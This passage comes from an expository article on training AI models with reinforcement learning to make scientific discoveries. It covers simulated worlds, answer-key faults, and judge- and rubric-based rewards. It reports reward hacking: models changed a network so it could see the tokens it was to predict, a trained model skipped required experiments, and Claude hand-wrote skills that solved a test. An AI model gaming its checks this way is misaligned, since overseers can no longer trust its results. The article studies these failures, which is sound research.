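$$r^{-(3-2\alpha)}$$

where *r* is the distance between two particles. This is an ordinary power law. The marking guide nevertheless reserves its top marks for explanations that name the fractional operator instead of a power law. Shetty and Braga-Neto looked at each model's average results in each world. In the two faulty worlds, all 15 cases with accurate predictions failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without the fault.

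The comparison is small, and 11 of the 15 cases come from one world whose marking guide has another error. The guide describes the force as weakening more slowly with distance than the usual force in two dimensions, but in the simulation it weakens faster. Models could have lost marks for describing the force correctly, so it isn't clear how much each error contributed.

This fault makes benchmark scores too low, and it could do more harm in training. If no rollout names the fractional operator, the model learns nothing from the group. If one of 64 names it by luck, that rollout gets a very large advantage and the model learns to guess the designer's preferred term. The reward is wrong because the answer key contains something that the evidence doesn't support, much as it would be if it treated 35.5 as the atomic weight of a pure element.

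Designers can avoid the fault by checking for it first, as Lorup does. It may also be uncommon in simple systems. When Shetty and Braga-Neto checked 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations, the first batch of data was enough to determine the unknowns in 60 of them.

An agent can also lose credit for following its data, even when the answer key is correct. Shetty and Braga-Neto invented a world whose force law contained an exponent of 2.5, and they accepted answers between 2.2 and 2.8. A hidden charge distorted the readings, so an exponent of about 2.1 fitted the data best. One of the agents' tools had been giving them wrong information about the fit. After the researchers corrected it, the agents' average error fell from 0.56 to 0.40, but the number of runs that earned credit for the exponent also fell, from six of eight to four. Credit fell because an agent that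 reported the best fit to its data would be marked wrong, though eight runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

### Ruling out shortcuts

An agent may also get the right answer without doing any science. This is why Lorup tests each level with scripted programs before admitting it, and sets a limit for each program's success rate:

- The ideal reasoner, or oracle (at least 75%), keeps track of every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far, or how probable each one is. It runs the experiment that best divides them and answers when one remains.
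- The best strategy that skips the reasoning (at most 25%) depends on the task. It could mean testing things in a fixed order or fitting a line to data that the agent did nothing to produce.
- The known shortcuts (at most 35% each) include always measuring at the two ends of the safe range and submitting the correct answer to a different instance.

The oracle's limit shows that the agent receives enough information to solve the level. The other two limits show that guessing and habit don't score well. Lorup believes that no earlier discovery environment tested each level this way. NewtonBench, for instance, includes a trial in which models answer without data, but Zheng and colleagues did not use it to select tasks.

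In all, 178 levels passed. Lorup acknowledges that the rule can't exclude shortcuts nobody thought of. Training would also still favor a shortcut that works 30% of the time if the model succeeds only 10% of the time when it solves levels as intended.

### Where strong models still fail

The easier levels of Openhagen Worlds suit models with a few billion parameters, and the best models solve nearly all of them. Lorup therefore added a harder tier of 86 levels. Roughly half pose a single harder question. The rest are campaigns in which the agent answers three, five or at least eight questions in turn about one hidden system, with later questions depending on earlier answers. A campaign counts as solved only if every answer is right.

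The table shows results on 84 instances. Lorup ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with two token budgets. The smaller allowed 16,384 tokens per call at the default reasoning effort, and the larger allowed up to 393,216 at maximum effort.

| Task | Instances | Flash, smaller budget | Flash, larger budget | GPT-6.1 Sol | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harder question | 42 | 19 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
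| Three stages | 14 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Five stages | 14 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Eight or more stages | 14 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 84 | 32 | 57 | 71 | 79 |

Much of the apparent inability at the smaller budget came from too little room to reason, although Lorup raised the effort setting at the same time, so the effects of budget and effort can't be separated. Lorup had also designed the tier so that Flash would solve about 10–40% of the hardest level in each family, which biases Flash's scores downwards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the oracle except on the longest campaigns.

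Errors build up over a campaign. In a larger set of runs at the smaller budget, Flash answered the first question correctly in 81–85% of the campaigns it finished. It answered the third question correctly in 55% of three-stage campaigns, the fifth in 49% of five-stage campaigns and the eighth in 38% of the longest ones. About half of the failed five-stage campaigns had already gone wrong by the second question.

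In the longest campaigns, old readings also disappear from view, so the agent has to decide what to copy into a notebook. Flash solved 96% of the five-stage group-testing campaigns but only 6% of the eight-stage ones.

Lorup then looked for tasks that would be hard for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding more hidden structure to a single question made little difference, and the model still solved seven or eight of every eight instances. In longer campaigns, it solved none of eight instances in several families, while the oracle solved all eight. In 29 of the 32 long-campaign failures Lorup examined, the model had written fewer notes than the notebook could hold.

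These results show that a strong model can usually find the right law once a designer has specified the kinds of law that are possible, but that it keeps poor records over a long investigation. Real research also needs good records, but a trainer could teach record-keeping in an environment without any science.

### What training on these worlds has achieved

According to Lorup, DiscoveryWorld, NewtonBench, PhysGym and DiscoverPhysics have been used to test models but not to train them. SciDisco, the system of hidden evidence graphs, trained a model to analyse data, not to choose experiments. The evidence on whether simulated experiments can teach discovery therefore rests heavily on Lorup's two studies, both from a single-author preprint of November 2026. Outsiders would find the first study hard to repeat, because Lorup offers the suite under licence and withholds the exact mixture of training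 data.

The first study used expert iteration. A 9-billion-parameter model played many instances, and Lorup trained it to imitate its successful attempts and some by larger models. On new instances from the 12 discovery families it had trained on, its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. On three families kept out of training, its success rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, though it stayed at zero on one of them. Three families are too few to show that the improvement would extend to others.

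Part of the gain came from learning to reply in the right form, not from better reasoning. Before training, the model ended 59% of its group-testing attempts with replies that contained no valid action. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 33% to 80%, mostly because it learned to avoid such replies. In the five discovery families where it had never succeeded, it gained at most one success. This is the same obstacle that RL faces on tasks that are too hard.

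The model also learned a shortcut on tasks that asked for a combined effect in a causal graph, which the agent should measure by intervening. It relied on passive observations alone for 5 of 23 such questions before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. Its success rate on this family of tasks hardly changed, from 11% to 14%. Passive observations gave an acceptable answer only 7–16% of the time, far below Lorup's limit for shortcuts, but the model succeeded about as rarely when it intervened. The admission rule worked as intended, yet the model still learned to skip the experiment. Lorup suggests keeping only successes in which the agent ran the necessary experiment.

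The second study started from the same 9-billion-parameter model and, after a short warm-up, trained it with RL on a new family of "replication worlds" outside the main suite. Each world gives the agent a laboratory's claim that a treatment works, the laboratory's data, a log of quality problems and a budget for another experiment. The agent has to analyse the data, decide whether to keep the claim, design and run a replication, and decide again. The verifier recalculates each analysis and gives a reward of 1 only if every step follows the laboratory's stated rules. Lorup trained on 384 worlds with eight attempts at each, which took 9.4 hours on one processor.

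| Test | Before RL | After RL | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New replication worlds | 22.1% | 72.1% | 44.6% |
| Comparing two measurement methods | 14.1% | 12.5% | 35.9% |
| Broader laboratory data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% | 84.9% |
| Complete laboratory workflows | 44.7% | 45.4% | 89.5% |

The rise from 22.1% to 72.1% is large, and none of the 30 test worlds had appeared in training. The trained model also beat Flash on these worlds, but Flash had to work within the small model's token limits, so its score understates what it can do. On the two broader tests, where Flash could use more tokens, it scored far higher than the trained model.

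The improvement was narrow, as the other rows show. The model got no better at deciding whether a new measurement method could replace an old one, although that task ran on related laboratory software. When Lorup gave a third of the training to this task in a separate run, success on it rose to 32.8%, but success on replication reached only 58.3%. On the broader test of data analysis, the trained model gained because it finished more questions in the required format; its accuracy on questions it answered both before and after training stayed at about 64%. It also solved four of seven problems that used real data, compared with six before training. Seven problems and a single training run are too few to show that training made the model worse, but they give no sign that the skill carried over.

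Replication worlds also teach a skill that is closer to auditing a result than to discovering one. The brief states the claim, the smallest effect that matters and the rule for deciding, and the model learns to apply the rule without mistakes. That would be valuable in a laboratory, where people often make such mistakes.

So RL can quickly teach a small model a demanding scientific procedure if someone builds enough worlds. If every kind of task needs its own worlds, as these results suggest, the number of worlds people can build limits what RL can teach. Wiemann and colleagues found that models passed many more worlds in their benchmark in five attempts than in one, so RL could probably raise the scores, but they say this is no evidence that the skill would extend to science in general.

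### What the designer has already decided

Lorup's oracle can list the hypotheses that fit the evidence because the designer defined the possible hypotheses beforehand. The astronomers who studied Mercury's orbit had no such list, and if they had written one, it would not have included general relativity. A model trained on generated worlds gets much more practice at eliminating candidate hypotheses than at thinking of one that nobody has described.

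The instructions can reveal more than their writers intend. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables matter. In another world that Shetty and Braga-Neto invented, the agents worked out how hidden charges entered the force law in all eight runs that allowed suitable experiments. But the task had told the agents that each body had an unobserved property, and the researchers say the result is not evidence of unprompted discovery. Even the warning in DiscoverPhysics that the laws may differ from our own is a hint that real scientists seldom get. One of the scenes in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) is a room with ordinary physics, which makes it possible to catch an agent that reports strange laws where there are none.

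DiscoverPhysics is a good attempt at making simulated worlds stranger. But Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they designed its unusual physics themselves, and that every new world needs a person to think of it and write a marking guide. If a world contained something its designer hadn't thought of, the marking guide wouldn't cover it.

Simulated measurements are also cleaner than real ones. The main DiscoverPhysics tests add a little random noise but no instrument faults, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs NewtonBench with no noise. According to the unsigned summary, a noise level of just 0.0001 lowered accuracy on NewtonBench by 12–16%, while Wiemann and colleagues describe the effect as a halving. More recent models may handle noise better. In one DiscoverPhysics world, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well when the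 noise was half as large as the variation in the data, because it designed its experiments to reduce the noise's effect.

Random noise is easier to handle than systematic error, though, because it averages out over repeated measurements, while a poor electrode contact in a battery experiment gives the same wrong reading every time. Designers can simulate such faults too, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 16 of Lorup's puzzles that involved a drifting instrument. But the designer had to think of the drift first, and Lorup attributes the model's success partly to being told what kinds of explanation were possible. In a real laboratory, discovering that the instrument drifts can take most of the effort.

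Finally, the agent in these worlds doesn't have to choose the question. It decides what to measure, but the task specifies what to find, such as the contaminated sample, the force law, or whether a claim holds up. A designer could put several unexplained effects into one world and let the agent choose which to pursue, but would then have to decide beforehand how much each question was worth so that the reward could reflect it.

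## What happens when real machine-learning experiments set the reward?

Machine-learning research avoids some of the weaknesses of simulated worlds. Its experiments are real, so nobody has built in the answer, but a trainer can still run hundreds of them. If RL can teach discovery in any science, it should work in machine learning first.

Even so, only part of the field is suitable. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) searched 1,387 papers that conferences had singled out for ones they could turn into research tasks. They removed theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed too much computing power. That left 90, from which they chose five by hand.

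### From an idea to a reward

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that rewards research ideas according to how well they work. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that convincing ideas from language models often disappointed once people carried them out. In the new system, each idea goes through four stages:

1. A language model, the ideator, reads some baseline code and describes an idea for improving it, with a summary of the changes needed.
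2. Another model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. It gets up to two chances to repair a version that doesn't fit the baseline code, and the system uses the first version that fits.
3. A scheduler finds free GPUs, the processors that train AI models.
4. The GPUs run the experiment and return a score, which becomes the ideator's reward. If the experiment crashes, the reward is 0.

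Stages 2 to 4 make up the automated executor, which stays the same while the ideator learns.

Si and colleagues gave the ideator two research problems. The pre-training problem comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The post-training problem is to improve on GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a fixed time to solve mathematics problems. The score is the share of validation problems the model gets right.

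Using the speedrun's own measure as the reward would have made some experiments take far longer than others, so the researchers stopped every pre-training run after 25 minutes and used one divided by the validation loss as a proxy reward. They timed only the best recipe on the original task.

Si and colleagues also had to add safeguards because, during development, models several times changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the network. They kept the evaluation settings fixed and made the final test predict one token at a time, so that later tokens could not leak. For the post-training problem, they put the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not open or change.

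The reward also depends on which model writes the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own post-training ideas to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. An ideator trained with GPT-5 as its programmer would get a reward of 0 for many ideas that another model could have gotten to run.

### What search found

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the ideator's weights unchanged. In each round, the ideator writes some variants of ideas that have already beaten the baseline and some ideas that are meant to be new. The search starts with an equal split and gradually shifts towards variants. After ten rounds, the best results were as follows:

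| Problem | Baseline | Search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: minutes to reach the target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human score of 68.8% comes from the best student solution in a Stanford course that set the problem as an assignment, while the human time of 2.1 minutes was the record on the speedrun's public leaderboard in December 2025. Search did about as well as a very good student, but its pre-training recipe took more than nine times as long as the specialists' best.

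Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% by simplifying GRPO. It found that removing the cap on changes in probability worked better in this case, then tuned the numerical settings. It had its best result by the second round. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

### A better average and the same best

The researchers then used the same executor to train an ideator with RL, applying ordinary GRPO to the open model Qwen3-30B. On the pre-training problem, each round tested 128 ideas on eight GPUs apiece, which would require 1,024 GPUs if they all ran at once.

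The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training problem. But the best reward in each round fluctuated without any clear upward trend, which matters because one excellent idea is worth more for discovery than many passable ones.

The model had settled on a few simple ideas. At the start, 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas proposed either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By round 68, 119 of the 128 did. Weight averaging is a sound idea, but the best recipe from search combined it with several other changes. The model's reasoning also became shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so shorter reasoning earned more reward.

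A simple example explains why RL would do this. Suppose idea A always scores 0.55, while idea B scores 0.70 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. A's average is 0.55 and B's is only 0.07. But if a researcher can try B 50 times and keep the best result, the chance of getting 0.70 at least once is

$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 99.5\%$$

Fifty tries at A would still give 0.55. Suppose a model proposes A and B equally often and trains with GRPO. The mean reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Each attempt at A gets an advantage of +0.85. A successful attempt at B gets +1.38, but B fails nine times out of ten and each failure gets −1.10. B's average advantage is therefore −0.85, so the model learns to propose A.

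GRPO works as intended here by favoring A, the safe idea, because A has the better average. A is also the better choice for a laboratory that can run only a few experiments, say three, because B's expected best result exceeds 0.55 only after at least fifteen tries.

The proxy reward made matters worse on the pre-training problem. By Si and colleagues' figures, the unchanged baseline earns about 0.307, the best recipe from search earns about 0.318, and a crash earns 0. Suppose that 47 of 128 ideas crash, 80 run but only match the baseline, and one equals the best recipe from search. The mean reward is then 0.194, the same as at the start of training. The best idea gets an advantage of +0.84, and each of the 80 that match the baseline gets +0.76. GRPO would therefore reinforce the best idea only about 10% more strongly than an idea with no benefit.

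If every idea that ran merely matched the baseline, the increase in the share of ideas that ran, from 63% to 80%, would account for the whole improvement in the average. On both problems, the trained model's average was still below the unchanged baseline's score, because so many ideas failed or made things worse.

Giving a reward of 0 to every idea that failed to beat the baseline might have helped, because the one breakthrough would then have received an advantage of about +11.3. But the model would have learned nothing from rounds without a breakthrough, and an idea that beat the baseline by luck would have received the same large advantage.

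Si and colleagues tried three other remedies on the post-training problem, all of which still trained the model on average reward. They showed the model ideas from earlier rounds, rewarded longer reasoning, and penalised ideas that shared too many words with earlier ones. None produced a clear gain in the first rounds, so the team stopped each one early.

Their results don't establish that search is better than RL, since the search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. RL can also make some progress on this kind of problem. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained an agent on the nanoGPT speedrun with an objective that favours reward per unit of time. The agent reached a lower loss than one trained with ordinary RL in the same time budget. One of its edits combined faster GPU code with a change to the learning-rate schedule. This is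 useful engineering, but the paper compares the result with ordinary RL, not with the human record.

### Poor ideas or poor execution?

When a score is low, it isn't obvious whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. Garikaparthi and colleagues designed a test that helps separate the two. Each of their five tasks gives an agent the data, evaluation code and baseline methods from a published paper, but not the paper's new method. The agent has to invent its own method and beat the strongest baseline.

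An agent running GPT-5 did this in one of 15 runs, and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run worked on a method for explaining predictions about time series. It scored 0.589 on one of the task's two main measures, above the published solution's 0.463, but its 0.525 on the other measure was below even the baseline's 0.573.

The researchers then told the agent the main idea behind the missing method. This should have helped a great deal if a lack of good ideas had been holding the agent back. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline. On a task that required generating artificial training data, it understood the plan, but its generator never produced any data, and its score was under 2% of the published one. Garikaparthi and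 colleagues conclude that execution limited the agent more than a lack of ideas did.

This may be changing, since newer models probably write and debug experiments more reliably than GPT-5. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI automates implementation and testing, the bottleneck is moving from execution to ideas. If so, it matters more that those ideas are narrow.

GPT-5's ideas were already narrow. In more than 20 runs on the task about forgetting, its methods had different names, but all of them combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing what the network had already learned. Nobody had trained the agent on these tasks, so RL on research ideas can't be the only cause of the narrowness.

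### Loops that narrow without any training

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this narrowing over hundreds of experiments. Its loops follow autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each loop, a language model, which itself never changes, edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if a chosen score improves.

Over 500 iterations on four tasks, the edits continued to touch different lines of code, and the amount of text that differed between them hardly changed. But when He and colleagues grouped the edits by purpose, they found that the number of active groups fell by 50–70%. The model was making the same few kinds of change in new places. Making its choices more random had little effect.

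The improvements also carried over only partly when the researchers audited each loop on related tests that the model could not see. For instance, they tested a loop that fine-tuned a model on school mathematics with harder mathematics and science questions. The table shows gains after 300 iterations. The audited gains are the reported gains multiplied by the reported share that carried over.

| Task | Gain on the loop's own score | Audited gain | Audited gain, random edits | Audited gain, DAPS |
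|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (reduction in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Writing prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Less than half of each gain carried over to the audit. Some loss is expected because the audit tests somewhat different skills, but the random-edits column suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In those runs, the loop drew edits at random from a pool that the language model had written at the start. Its gains on its own score were only about half as large, but 74–81% of them carried over. The adaptive loop gained only slightly more on the audit than random selection did.

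DAPS (Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling) is the remedy that He and colleagues propose. It makes three changes to the loop:

- It draws several candidate edits and favours the kinds of change that the loop has used least.
- It rejects candidates whose purpose is too similar to any of the last 200 accepted edits.
- Every ten iterations, it checks the audit score, and if the loop's own score has pulled too far ahead, it goes back to an earlier version of the program.

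This nearly doubled the audited gains and barely lowered the loop's own score. Because DAPS uses the audit, a fairer test is a set of blind evaluations that no part of the system uses. On those evaluations, 74% of the gain carried over, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. The first two changes, which need no audit, raised the blind figure to 67% on their own, so variety accounts for most of the improvement.

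The result may also explain why Si and colleagues' repetition penalty had so little effect. The penalty compared the words in the ideas, but He and colleagues found that surface variety can stay the same while the underlying methods converge. A model could avoid such a penalty by rephrasing, although Si and colleagues did not test whether theirs did.

### Rewarding the best attempt

Another response is to change what RL maximises. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains coding models on the expected highest reward among *k* attempts (max@*k*). In the earlier example, max@50 is 0.70 for idea B and 0.55 for idea A, so this objective favours B.

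However, *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that learning to maximise max@*k* is in general *k* times more demanding than ordinary RL. The best behaviour also depends on the highest reward so far. For example, once B has scored 0.70, another try at A cannot improve the maximum.

For tasks that a model simply passes or fails, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related objective. If *p* is the chance of success, then

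$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that *k* attempts all fail. Ordinary RL uses only the first term, which covers a single attempt. Adding more terms gives more credit for succeeding at least once in many tries. With all terms included, a task that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times as much weight as in ordinary RL. This version requires pass-or-fail results, so it does not directly fit the speedrun, which produces a validation loss.

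Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and give up the aim of producing a generally better model. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on one open problem and keeps only the best solution it finds. Its objective is

$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where *R* is the reward and β sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. When β is small, J ranks ideas by their average, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. For the two ideas above, A scores 0.55β and B scores log(0.9 + 0.1e^(0.7β)). B overtakes A when β reaches about 15.4. No fixed value worked well throughout training, so the method keeps adjusting β.

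TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It ranks them by the best results they have led to, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. With an open model and about $500 of computing per problem, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 for a number-theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. It also beat every human entry in one contest to write fast GPU code, but not the best one in a similar contest.

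Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the first of these GPU contests with parts of the method removed. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| What training maximised | Starting point | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| J, with adjustable β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
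| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| J, with adjustable β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

Changing the objective made almost no difference when each attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions accounted for most of the improvement, and the method beat the best human only when it combined reuse with the new objective. The row for average reward from scratch shows a setup close to that of Si and colleagues, who also trained on one problem at a time with nothing to build on. That setup barely improved on sampling without training, which agrees with their result. These figures come from a single contest, so the contribution of each change could differ on other problems.

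Training can abandon a promising direction too soon, even when the objective favours the maximum, because an idea may score poorly until someone has refined it. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for curiosity to the same kind of training. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change after each token, and the model gets a bonus when it picks an unlikely token and the prediction is unusually wrong. Averaged over three runs, the bonus improved results on five of six mathematical problems. The model's programs also became more varied in structure, but Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the ideas behind them were more varied.

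*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which chooses the strategy, while a larger fixed model writes the solution. This resembles Si and colleagues' split between ideator and executor, and it avoids the cost of retraining the larger model.

These methods address the problem of averages well when the goal is a better solution to one well-defined problem, but they help much less in training a model to have good ideas in general. TTT-Discover optimises each model for its own problem, so its record results are no evidence that the model improved at others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that it works only with continuous rewards, where a slightly better solution scores slightly higher. The score must also measure the right thing. TTT-Discover beat the standard methods for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, but a biologist who reviewed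 the result warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

### When a more accurate grader makes it worse

Zou and colleagues tried to train a model whose ideas would be useful across tasks. They collected code changes from the histories of software projects, along with evidence of whether each change had helped. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the successful changes. They then trained a second model, a verifier, to predict how useful a change would be, and used its predictions as the reward for RL.

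On the task it trained on, the model improved both its average reward and the best of eight attempts. RL can therefore improve the best result as well as the average, although here the scores came from the verifier and not from new experiments. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight barely changed. The ideas also became concentrated in a few families of methods, though their wording stayed almost as varied as before.

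Ideas concentrated more in one family when the verifier was more accurate. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common family made up 49.1% of ideas with the least accurate verifier, 58.8% with the middle one and 62.5% with the most accurate. If one family really does give better results on average, a more accurate verifier will reward it more consistently, and RL will favour it more. A trainer could therefore have a perfectly accurate verifier and still end up with a model that explores too little.

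Their remedy lowers the reward for ideas from families that usually score well and raises it for ideas from families that usually score badly, but leaves the reward for the best idea in each family unchanged. The researchers tested the result by implementing the proposals on a commercial recommender system and measuring whether they worked.

| Source of ideas | Success in one try | Success in three tries |
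|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| Trained model, no handicap | 68% | 79% |
| Trained model, with handicap | 69% | 83% |

The trained model did far better than the experts and GPT-5.5, even though it is small. However, Zou and colleagues build their training data from the history of each system they want to improve, an advantage that a general model like GPT-5.5 lacks. Most of the gain came without the handicap, which added one percentage point for a single try and four for three tries, because variety helps most when someone can test several ideas.

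## Can published papers, rubrics and judges supply the reward?

The machine-learning experiments in the previous section ran in minutes or hours, but a medical trial can take years, and a half-trained model would propose many trials that nobody should run on patients. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) suggests learning from published papers instead. Somebody has already paid for the research, and a paper contains a question, a method and a result. A trainer can therefore ask a model to repeat the experiment, to plan a study that answers the question, or to predict which of two ideas turned out better. But a repeated experiment or a written plan has no answer key, so the trainer also needs a judge, usually another language model.

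### Replicating a published figure

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe Replica, a set of 310 tasks that the AI developer Inherent made from 100 papers. Each task gives an agent a paper with one results figure removed, an hour, and a seventh of a GPU. The agent has to run an experiment that reproduces the figure. Many of the original experiments were far too large for this budget, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. The grading works as follows:

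1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a marking guide, or rubric, for the task. It doesn't see the missing figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claims instead of details such as the range of an axis.
2. The agent makes its attempt without seeing the rubric.
3. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to study the original figure and the agent's figure, code and full record of work, and it can run the code again.
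4. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and honesty. The reward is the average.

To check the judge, the researchers asked 19 PhD holders and PhD students to rank six attempts at a task. The tasks were the ten on which the judge disagreed most with a simpler judge that had the same instructions for every task. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

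| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge with people | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge is fairly consistent, but it agreed with people on only about six pairs in ten, where chance would give five. People didn't agree with one another much more often. When the two judges ordered a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (*p* = 0.109). These were the most disputed tasks, so agreement is probably better on ordinary ones. Late in training, Falck and colleagues averaged three judgements per attempt to reduce noise, but averaging can't remove a consistent bias.

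They used these rewards to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that plans the experiments and delegates much of the programming to Codex. Its training tasks came from machine-learning papers. The 68 held-out tasks came from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and crystal design. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average score on these tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. On the tasks it had trained on, it beat both models 73% of the time.

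These are Inherent's own figures, and the judge behind them also supplied the training reward, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Two checks suggest this doesn't fully explain its results. Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds using the judge's feedback, which hardly helped. People who didn't know which agent had made which attempt also ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

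Some of Faraday's better attempts were more honest experiments. For example, one figure shows whether an agent called Voyager can reuse skills it has learned on new crafting tasks. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills by hand, including ones that solved the test, while Faraday had the agent learn them first. A grader that compared only the figures could have missed this difference.

### Marking a plan against a rubric

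Goel and colleagues, working at Meta, skip the experiment. For each paper, a language model extracts a research goal and a list of requirements for a good plan, and another model cuts the list to ten. One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of its requirements repeat the goal, such as that the method must be fully automatic, while others are not stated in it, such as that the method should detect when to stop revising.

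The model being trained writes a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan, using the requirements and a summary of the paper's solution. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan follows all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and overlooking no flaws. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words. The copy is no more capable than the model it grades, but checking a plan against the requirements is easier than writing a plan without them.

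Twenty-five experts then compared plans for 100 machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They also considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 44%.

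The method needs no simulator or laboratory, so it can work in fields where the methods of the last two sections can't. Training on medical papers improved plans for other sciences more than training on papers from those sciences did, according to a panel of language models. This may be because good planning is similar across fields, or because the model mainly learned the general features of plans that graders like.

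A rubric taken from a paper also favours that paper's own method. In the documentation example, one requirement is that the plan imitate how people learn tools by trial and error. A plan that reached the goal another way would lose that mark, even if it worked better.

### Predicting what later work bore out

A trainer can avoid marking plans by asking questions whose answers are now on record. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from two papers' titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. They used 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, with each pair matched by field and date. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7% on one test, and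 from 71.7% to 83.1% on a second test of papers from 2025. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training.

They then used a smaller version of this predictor to reward another model for its research ideas. The model writes a group of *G* follow-up ideas to a paper, and the predictor compares every idea with every other. Idea *i* earns its share of wins:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

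where *s* is 1 if idea *i* beats idea *j* and 0 otherwise. This mostly avoids the groups that teach nothing, because some ideas nearly always win more often than others. But the average reward is always one half, so a group of eight useless ideas gives as strong a signal as a group of eight brilliant ones.

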